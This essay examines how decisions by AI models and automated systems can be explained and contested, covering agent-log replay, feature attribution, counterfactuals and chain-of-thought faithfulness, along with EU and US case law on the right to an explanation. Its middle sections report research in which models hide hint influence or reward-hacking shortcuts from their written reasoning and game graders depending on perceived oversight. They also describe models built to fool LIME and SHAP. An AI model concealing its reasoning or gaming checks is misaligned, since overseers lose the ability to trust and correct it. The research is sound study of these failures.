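| Stock levels, marketplace listings and other outside data | The rerun has to start from the same situation |
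| Sampling settings and the position in the sequence of random numbers | The same random draws have to come up again |
| Chips, software versions and the grouping of requests on the server | Differences in rounding can change a word |
| The sender and time of each message, and the message it answers | Logs from different owners have to fit together |
| The same information for the suppliers' agents | A changed message needs a new reply |

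None of the 47 platforms that Azarang surveyed keeps even the pump firm's side of this record by default.

A record can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They restored each state with the same random seed and compared what happened next with the original run. The continuation differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include how far the original run had got in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

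Before this repair, five restored copies of each state had agreed with each other in all 24 cases, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the fault. Likewise, an expert witness who reruns the valve negotiation five times and gets €120 every time has not shown that the reruns match what happened on the original night. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that investigators first rerun the agent with nothing changed, compare the result with the original and report how often the two agree. Exact agreement may be impossible when the model runs on another company's servers. Investigators would then have to run both the corrected and the uncorrected version many times and compare how often each one fails. This can show that a correction makes such purchases rarer, but not that it would have prevented this one.

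## Do explanations of a model's output show what caused it?

Rerunning a negotiation requires records that firms rarely keep, so developers have built software meant to explain a single output more directly. The most widely studied methods suit models whose input is a short table of facts, such as a bank's data on a loan applicant. The small trader whose bid a public authority's software rejected is therefore an easier first case than the valves.

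Suppose the software rejects a bid only if the bidder has never held a public contract and also asks for payment in advance. Both are true of the trader, who wants to know how much each fact counted.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Many methods use Shapley values, the same idea that *Causal Agent Replay* applied to the steps of a log. The software starts from a baseline, which is another bidder chosen for comparison. It replaces the baseline's facts with the trader's one at a time and records how much each replacement changes the output:

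score of an input = average, over all orders of replacement, of (output after replacing it − output just before)

In the table, 1 means rejection and 0 means acceptance.

| Baseline | Order of replacement | Change due to being new | Change due to advance payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm, payment on delivery | New first | 0 | 1 |
| Established firm, payment on delivery | Payment first | 1 | 0 |
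| **Score with this baseline** | | **½** | **½** |
| New firm, payment on delivery | Either | 0 | 1 |
| **Score with this baseline** | | **0** | **1** |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function to show that each set of scores is correct for its baseline. It is reasonable to compare the trader with either the authority's usual contractors or a newcomer whose bid succeeded. But if the trader suspects the authority of shutting out newcomers, only the comparison with the usual contractors supports that suspicion.

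Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a joint payoff satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. This uniqueness can make scores that divide a model's output among its inputs this way look more objective than they are, because the theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely offer a neutral reference point.

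Some explanation software fills in a missing input with values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose a model uses only a bidder's postcode, and one postcode area contains all the foreign-owned bidders and no others. Ownership then reveals the postcode, so it gets half the score even though the model never reads it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that an unused input is certain to score zero only if the software ignores such links between inputs. But software that ignores them tests the model on bidders that could not exist, such as a foreign-owned firm outside that area.

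Lenders face these choices when they give reasons for refusing credit. The method in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares a refused applicant with accepted ones, swaps related facts between them in blocks, and treats the block with the highest average score as the leading candidate reason. It does not check whether the applicants created by these swaps are plausible. The grouping also affects the scores, because a block's score generally differs from the sum of the scores its facts would get separately.

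The valve purchase is much harder to treat this way. If each of the forty messages counts as an input, there are 2^40 combinations to test, or about a trillion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around twenty inputs, so software tests a sample of the combinations instead. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists this sampling among the reasons why one decision can receive several explanations, along with the choice of comparison data and the training of the model. Deleting a message also leaves later replies to something nobody sent.

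### What happened when researchers tested the scores

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are two of the best-known explanation programs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both depend on how the model treats artificial cases, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this.

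Slack and colleagues built models that decided purely on race or gender when a case resembled real data, but switched to a harmless input when it looked like one of the artificial copies used to generate explanations. They tested the models on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They reported that the explanations did not flag race or gender as important, even though the models used nothing else on real cases. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) proposed defences. An investigator who can read the code also has a good chance of finding the switch.

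Honest users also have trouble choosing between explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method indicated that the applicant's bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal, while another indicated that it had weighed against refusal. In a separate study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses showed that the participant either used an arbitrary rule to choose between explanations, such as sticking to a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

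*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addressed disagreement between explanation methods by training models so that the methods agree more often. That would spare data scientists some confusion, but methods can agree and still fail to answer the question a court is asking.

In a dispute, whoever provides the explanation may benefit from disagreement between explanation methods. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) separated cooperative uses, such as a developer looking for bugs, from cases like a refused loan, where the bank would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest. The bank can try respectable methods, settings and comparison data until it finds an explanation that suits it, without needing a trick like the one Slack and colleagues built. Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on one prediction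 about one person and got four markedly different explanations. With two groups of people in the data, they moved almost all the weight from one input to the other by changing which groups the baseline included.

They also trained a model to classify breast tumours with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on randomly shuffled diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart. A plausible explanation is therefore not even good evidence that a model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues concluded that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the owner's explanations and test the model directly.

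*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) states the problem mathematically. Many methods are "complete", meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline. Suppose a model computes risk from price alone, and the risk is 0.2 at both the trader's price of €8 and the baseline price of €12. A complete method must then give price a score of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The trader might conclude that price did not matter, even though the risk could be 0.6 at €9.

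Their theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If the models are as flexible as neural networks, two of them can have identical scores for a case even though increasing an input raises one model's output and lowers the other's. So no way of reading scores from SHAP and similar methods is guaranteed to predict the effect of changing an input better than a coin toss. Many individual scores will still indicate the right direction, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods failed on average across eight standard datasets. They recommend stating the exact question and then running the model many times with the relevant input changed.

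*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally good models can rely on different inputs, as two versions of the purchasing agent trained from different starting weights might.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024), by three members of the 2022 group, takes a more constructive approach. It compares explanations to statistics such as averages, which are useful only to people who know what they measure. By that standard, the trader's scores of ½ and ½ are decent evidence if the authority names the baseline and lets someone else recompute the scores with a different baseline.

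### Many true counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, for example "the authority would have accepted the bid if the price had been €3 lower". Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it with the lower price. If the model then accepts the bid, the statement is true of the model, regardless of the choice of baseline.

The problem is that many such statements can be true at once. Suppose a different bid-sifting model awards two points for each past contract, one for each day of faster delivery and one for each euro off the price. A bid needs ten points and the trader's has seven. The bid would have passed if delivery had been three days faster, if the price had been €3 lower, if the trader had two more past contracts, or if the trader had one more contract and delivered one day faster. Counting only whole units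 and leaving out unnecessary changes, there are seven ways to reach at least ten points.

If the model also deducted three points from any bidder based abroad, as this trader is, being based domestically would be an eighth way. The authority could truthfully give the trader any of the first seven without mentioning the eighth, which might support a claim of discrimination.

Software that generates counterfactual explanations usually looks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but someone has to decide how to compare a change of one day with a change of one euro. On a standard set of German credit data with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual. For a typical person about whom two models agreed, fewer than half of the changes that reversed one model's decision also reversed the other's. A trader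 who acts on such an explanation may find that it no longer works after the authority updates its model.

### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a kind of explanation that a table-based model cannot give. In the valve case, the purchasing agent might have written that €120 was the unit price and that stock was low. Researchers can test whether this reasoning describes the real influences on the order by planting an influence themselves.

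In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user leans towards C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and they check whether the model mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used this test on 12 open models and collected 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had changed.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of swayed answers |
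|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Mentions of the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 88% of cases but in the final answer in only 33%. A firm that keeps only the answers therefore loses most of this evidence.

Even the 88% probably overstates how often the reasoning showed the hint's influence, because the count relied on keywords. A model can mention a hint but then justify the same answer on other grounds. *Lie to Me* (2026) and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) instead used language models to judge whether any step in the reasoning used the hint as a reason. That is closer to what a court would want to know, but it depends on those models reading the text correctly.

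Some influences take effect before the model has written anything. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models weighing sources responded to scientific-sounding descriptions of method but hardly at all to whether the statistics were possible. Four models showed this weakness whether written reasoning was switched on or off. The reasoning neither caused nor corrected the weakness, so reading it would be a poor way to discover the problem.

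Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that penalized shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too, and the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% rarer while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

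In a comparable run without the penalty, such words stayed about as frequent as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One small run cannot show how often this happens elsewhere, but the pump firm has good reason to ask its vendor whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning that the firm now wants to use as evidence.

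New designs may weaken this evidence further. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* cites a news report that OpenAI uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model repeats part of its internal computation before it writes the next word. The model could then do more of its reasoning without writing it down, though the news report found no such problem in practice with OpenAI's model Astra.

Changing the conditions and rerunning the model, as AISI did with Mythos 5, gives evidence that does not depend on the model's own explanation. *Why do models task game* used this method to study models that satisfy a grader without doing what the user wanted. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the behaviour depended on the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and partial credit.

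### Inspecting the computation

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a network while it produces an answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel computations, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, which did not match the computation they had traced. But the researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

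*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 2026 example in which the company gave the model an inequality that nobody could prove. An internal signal that researchers had labelled "desperate" rose as the model repeatedly failed, then dropped sharply once it settled on a trivial shortcut. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that the signal caused the model to take the shortcut. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the signal, rerun the attempt and see whether the model still took the shortcut.

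Shimao and Khern-am-nuai made such an intervention by altering numbers inside a model at a single word, which changed what it wrote next. These interventions require the model's weights, which a firm that rents its model usually does not have. In the valve case, an inspection might show that the phrase "box of ten" barely affected the price the agent recorded. It would not show why the supplier had put the phrase in an attachment, or why training had produced a model that neglects such phrases. Stein and Raidl treat the question about training as a separate kind of opacity, and the firm's claim against its vendor might depend on the answer.

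### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a widely cited 2019 article that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned, in part, that if a simple explanation matched the opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

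Rudin also argued that opaque models are not generally more accurate than interpretable ones when the data is a table of meaningful variables. Her best-known example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. A model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant can check those rules by hand and object to them, for instance because they treat men and women differently.

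Krishna and colleagues give the usual reply that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate. They also cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Bordt and colleagues expected most of their criticisms not to apply to interpretable models, but knew of no research that had tested such models in disputes. They also warned that requiring interpretable models could hold back innovation.

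Rudin has the better argument about the authority's bid-sifting software. The inputs are few and meaningful, the points system fits on one page, and a small loss of accuracy might be acceptable in exchange for rules that a rejected bidder can check. Her argument applies less well to an agent that reads strangers' messages, because nobody has written a short set of rules for interpreting ordinary language that works nearly as well as a large model.

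The pump firm could still divide the work between a language model and a short program. The model would read each offer and enter the price, unit and quantity in a form, and the program would use the form to decide whether to buy. The model could still misread a box of valves as a single valve, but the mistake would appear on the form as a unit price of €120, where the program or a human buyer could catch it. Investigators could fully explain the program's decision, but not how the model read the offer.

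### Several good explanations and an unexplained result

Even if every agent on a market were as interpretable as Rudin would like, the forty forecasters would still overshoot together. When an outcome is 30 units too high, each of them lowers it by 2, which leaves it 50 units too low.

Each agent's rule fully and correctly explains what that agent did, but none of the forty explanations covers the overshoot. A counterfactual that removes one agent helps little, because the outcome would still have been 48 units too low instead of 50. With only fifteen agents, the same rule would have hit the target exactly. The overshoot came from the number of agents acting at once. No agent takes that number as an input, so feature attribution for a single agent could not give it a score.

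Explanations of the individual agents leave a similar gap in the valve purchase. A faithful explanation of the purchasing agent would be that it took €120 as the price of one valve. A faithful explanation of the supplier's agent might be that it accepted any offer at or above its asking price. Each rule might have worked well for years with other partners, and the €240,000 bill resulted from the combination of the two. To explain the bill, an investigator needs both explanations and a record of the messages between the agents. In the forecasters' case, the investigator would also need to know how many agents were active and what rule each one followed, which may be impossible to find out in an open market.

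## What explanation can a person affected by a decision demand?

No general rule entitles a company to an explanation of a decision made by its trading partner's software, so the pump firm must seek one through its contracts or a lawsuit. Individuals have stronger rights. In the European Union, the most important come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers data about living people. It protects a trader who bids for public contracts under their own name, but generally not a limited company.

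Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the examples of cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

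To contest a decision, people need to know something about how it was made. Article 15(1)(h) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system, until a dispute over a phone contract largely settled the question.

### The €10 phone contract

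An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court documents as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by a specialist company, and the dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and argued that a trade secret protected the rest. A federal court ruled against the company in October 2019, and the ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, then refused CK's request to do so. It considered the explanation sufficient, although the company had added nothing since the ruling.

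CK took the city to court, where the judges noticed that the explanation contradicted the refusal. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK indicated very good credit, so anyone who read only the explanation would have assumed that the operator had accepted her. But the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list appears below, with an explanation of how CK could have used each item.

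| Information | Possible use |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex | Find incorrect data |
| The mathematical formula for the score | Recalculate the score |
| The value that the company gave her for each factor | See which factors lowered the score |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | See how large a change would have mattered |
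| Scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Check that the company really used this formula |

The last item involved other people's data. The expert wanted at least 25 comparable profiles, without anonymisation, according to Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, who proposed an answer before the judges ruled. With the full list, CK could have recalculated her own score and then tested the formula on the other profiles, but she would also have learned those people's details and the company's method.

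### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) creates a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it reached. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach that result (paragraph 58 of the judgment). Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). An organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse (paragraph 61). For a profile like CK's, the Court suggested that one acceptable explanation is to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result (paragraph 62).

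The word "actually" matters in CK's case because the company may have sent her a different profile from the one the operator used. If so, she had a right to see the real one. If the two results differed, the company also had to explain how it had reached the real one, since even a clear account of a calculation that nobody relied on would not meet this standard.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. Richard de la Tour had proposed that people be able to verify a "causal link" between the method and the result. The Court agreed with other parts of his opinion but left this test out of its answer. CK can therefore demand an explanation she understands, and she can check her personal data for mistakes under another part of Article 15. But the judgment does not clearly entitle her to everything she would need to check the explanation itself.

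An authority or a court may have to do that checking for her. Under paragraphs 74 to 76, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. The Vienna court had already pointed out that, under this procedure, the person may never see the details needed to find a mistake. The authority then needs the time and expertise to look for mistakes for the person.

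National courts have begun to apply the judgment. In May 2025, Rijo reports, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that complied with it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went into more detail in October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters SCHUFA had sent the four claimants. The letters listed each person's stored data and scores, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults or length of credit history.

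The German court held that if a score decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. SCHUFA cannot refuse just by calling its method a trade secret. It still won all four appeals, because a lower court in Dresden must first examine each score individually and the claimants must reword two requests that were too vague. The judges also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

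The condition that the score was decisive comes from a 2023 Court of Justice judgment, also about SCHUFA. A score itself counts as an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A customer refused by a bank may therefore need to find out how the bank used the score before they can make the credit bureau explain it.

### When other agents' moves affect the result

Paragraph 62 suits a system whose decisions depend only on the applicant, but it works less well when the result also depends on what other agents were doing at the time.

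Suppose an online lender's agent approves a loan if the applicant has enough money left each month after expenses. The lender borrows the money it lends, and its borrowing costs rise when more lenders' agents bid for the same money. The agent therefore requires applicants to have €300 left each month, plus €50 for each competing bidder. An applicant with €400 left each month applies while three competitors are bidding. The agent refuses the loan because the requirement is then €450.

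| Situation | Required | Applicant has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened, with three competitors | €450 | €400 | Refusal |
| €50 more a month, still three competitors | €450 | €450 | Approval |
| Same finances, two competitors | €400 | €400 | Approval |
| €50 more a month, four competitors | €500 | €450 | Refusal |

The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that another €50 a month would have been enough. This answer, the kind paragraph 62 suggests, omits that the same finances would have been enough with one fewer competitor. If the applicant cuts their spending by €50 and reapplies when five competitors are bidding, the requirement will be €550 and the agent will refuse again.

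The answer also assumes that the competitors would have behaved the same way whatever the applicant's finances. If their agents can see applications and bid more often for stronger applicants, the extra €50 might have attracted a fourth bidder, and the lender's agent would still have refused. The lender can work out from its own records what its agent would have done if the competitors had behaved the same way, but to account for their reactions it would have to know how their agents make decisions. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

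A lender that does what paragraph 62 describes may still not have explained enough, because that paragraph describes only something a court "could" accept, while the requirement to explain the procedure actually applied is binding. In this example, the procedure included counting the competing bidders. The Court also recognised in paragraph 42 that the logic behind a decision may involve "personal data and other data". The better reading is therefore that the lender must tell the applicant that its requirement rises with the number of bidders, that three were bidding and that the requirement was €450. The lender can explain this in two sentences without revealing any competitor's method.

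The applicant still would not learn why three competitors were bidding that night. The lender doesn't know, and Article 15(1)(h) doesn't require its competitors to give an explanation if they made no decision about the applicant.

If a language model made the decision partly at random, an honest explanation would give two approval rates. For example, the model might approve the application in three runs out of ten with the applicant's real finances, and in eight out of ten with €50 more.

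### Decisions that people make with AI

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Europe's data protection authorities say that a "token" human review does not take a decision outside the article, but the article may not apply if a bank employee seriously considers a score before refusing a loan. Two newer rights cover some of the decisions that Article 22 does not.

The Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act each provide a right to an explanation. The directive's right, in Article 18(8), applies if a credit check *involves* automated processing of personal data. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) discusses this right alongside the other European rights to an explanation.

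| Right | Decisions | What the person can request | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, human intervention and a review | 20 November 2026 |
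| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with legal or similarly significant effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect |

Article 86 applies to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment, creditworthiness and access to public benefits. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The person must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They request the explanation from the organisation that used the system, not from its developer.

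*Article 86, EU AI Act* (2024) also allows exceptions under other legislation, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone refused credit by a fully automated system will therefore mostly rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when, for example, a manager rejects a job applicant after reading a system's assessment. The employer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the manager's decision.

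The trader whose bid a public authority rejected cannot use Article 86, because Annex III does not list public procurement. But European procurement law requires authorities to tell an unsuccessful bidder, on request, why they rejected the bid.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it was not among the parts of the AI Act that the European Union postponed in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. The right has therefore applied since August, at least on paper.

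However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. They will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An organisation could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the relevant uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 by name but did not.

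A second obstacle, harder to overcome, is that under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would prevent someone refused a job today from relying on Article 86, because every system in use today was on the market before then. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a redesign.

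The older rights may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed GDPR amendments were still being negotiated in summer 2026. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22 and, since February 2026, has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards and stricter rules for sensitive data.

### Teachers who could not verify their scores

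In the United States, a person challenging a government decision can invoke the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Teachers in Houston relied on this right in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

The school district evaluated teachers partly with software from the company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. A teacher could lose their job because of a low score. SAS treated its source code and methods as trade secrets, and the district conceded that teachers could not verify or reproduce their scores from the information it gave them.

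A teacher's score also depended on data about other teachers. The district had told its staff that correcting one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the entire district, at considerable cost, and could change everyone else's results. The judge was troubled that one wrong score could alter all the others. As in the loan example, an explanation based only on the individual's data would have been incomplete.

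The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all, because the constitution lets governments use fairly blunt methods. But he allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, since teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. If a secret method is incompatible with due process, he thought the remedy was to stop the public body from using it rather than to make SAS reveal its secrets. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the scores remained unverifiable.

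The Houston ruling protects a person's ability to check a decision for errors, while the European judgment protects their ability to understand it. An explanation that a teacher could understand might satisfy the Court of Justice but still leave the teacher unable to detect a calculation error. An expert might find the error in the source code, but most teachers could not understand the code. CK's case shows why people need both an understandable explanation and a way to check it, since the explanation she received was easy to understand and apparently wrong.

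In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the disclosure of the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a public benefit that lowers electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, had sought the code for years. It based its claim on the public's right to information, not on a decision about a particular person. BOSCO applies written rules, so outsiders can look for mistakes by comparing its code with the legislation. Disclosing source code would reveal much less about a learned model.

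### Do human reasons meet the same standard?

People cannot always explain their own decisions either. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four pairs of stockings without knowing they were identical. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. A judge or official may similarly reach a conclusion and then write reasons to support it.

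John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard compared with human ones. Courts reviewing an official's decision mostly ask whether the facts, the law and the stated reasons support it, and rarely investigate what went on in the official's mind. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision.

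On this view, nobody needs to look inside the bid-sifting model to answer the trader's complaint. If the procurement rules allow the authority to reject newcomers who want payment in advance, and the trader is one, the rejection is justified. A second program or an employee could write the reasons after the model has produced its result. This would avoid the technical problems with explaining a model's output. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar quoted by SmarterArticles, considers such explanations a "regulatory fiction".

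But courts do not accept just any justification. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's decision on grounds the agency had not relied on at the time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official reason appeared to be a pretext. In both cases, the Court asked whether the reason offered was the one the agency had acted on. The requirement in CK's case to explain the procedure "actually applied" serves the same purpose.

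The actual cause of a decision also matters in discrimination claims. If the authority's model deducts points from foreign bidders, an employee could still cite a lawful reason for rejecting one, such as a slow delivery date, even though a domestic bidder with the same date might have won.

People can also hold an official to a stated reason. If the official says a bid failed because it requested advance payment, the trader can drop the request next time and expect either a different result or an explanation of what has changed. A reason that someone else writes for a model's output gives no such assurance, because it does not affect how the model treats the next bid. To give that assurance, the authority would have to check later decisions against the reasons it gave and override the model when they conflict.

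A model's decision is sometimes easier to examine than a person's. Engineers can run a saved model on the same bid as often as they like, changing only the nationality on the form, to see whether the decision changes. It is reasonable to demand this evidence when a model made the decision, even though no official could provide it, because an official can't be made to forget the bid and judge it again.

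How much the cause matters also depends on the reviewer's powers. A review body that can reassess the trader's bid itself could correct a wrong rejection without knowing why the model rejected it. A court that can only examine the authority's reasoning needs to know whether the reasons it was given played any part in the decision.

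## Who is bound when automated systems make a contract nobody expected?

The pump firm cannot make the supplier explain what its agent did, but it can try to avoid paying by arguing that the price was a mistake. Courts have long heard this argument about contracts made by people. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece, which made the skins much cheaper. The buyer tried to hold them to it, but the judge refused because the buyer could not reasonably have thought the sellers meant what they had written.

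The order for 2,000 valves contains much the same mistake, because the purchasing agent read the price of a box as the price of a single valve. But nobody at the supplier saw the order before the supplier's agent accepted it, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered who is bound when two trading programs make a contract nobody expected. As far as the judges knew, nobody had raised this kind of mistake in an algorithmic trading case before.

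Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, which means it kept offers to buy and sell open so that other users could always trade. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin. Quoine received no warning because the alert was switched off. Over the next six days, users used up the remaining orders.

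On the night of 19 April, Quoine's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price on offer, which soon came from the trading firm B2C2. B2C2's program normally set its prices using the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, the program's main designer, had added a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ethereum so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders. The market rate at the time was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

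In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 Bitcoin at the market rate. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 Bitcoin, but Quoine's software had spent around 3,000 on that customer's behalf. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine had also published a warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that users had not received enough notice for the warning to become part of their contracts. Quoine therefore had to argue that a mistake made the trades invalid.

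### The programmer's knowledge

The judges readily found that the two programs had made contracts, although nobody on either side knew beforehand that a trade would happen or at what price. The majority cited a 2007 English case in which the court held insurers to policies that software had issued automatically, sometimes without the insurers' knowledge.

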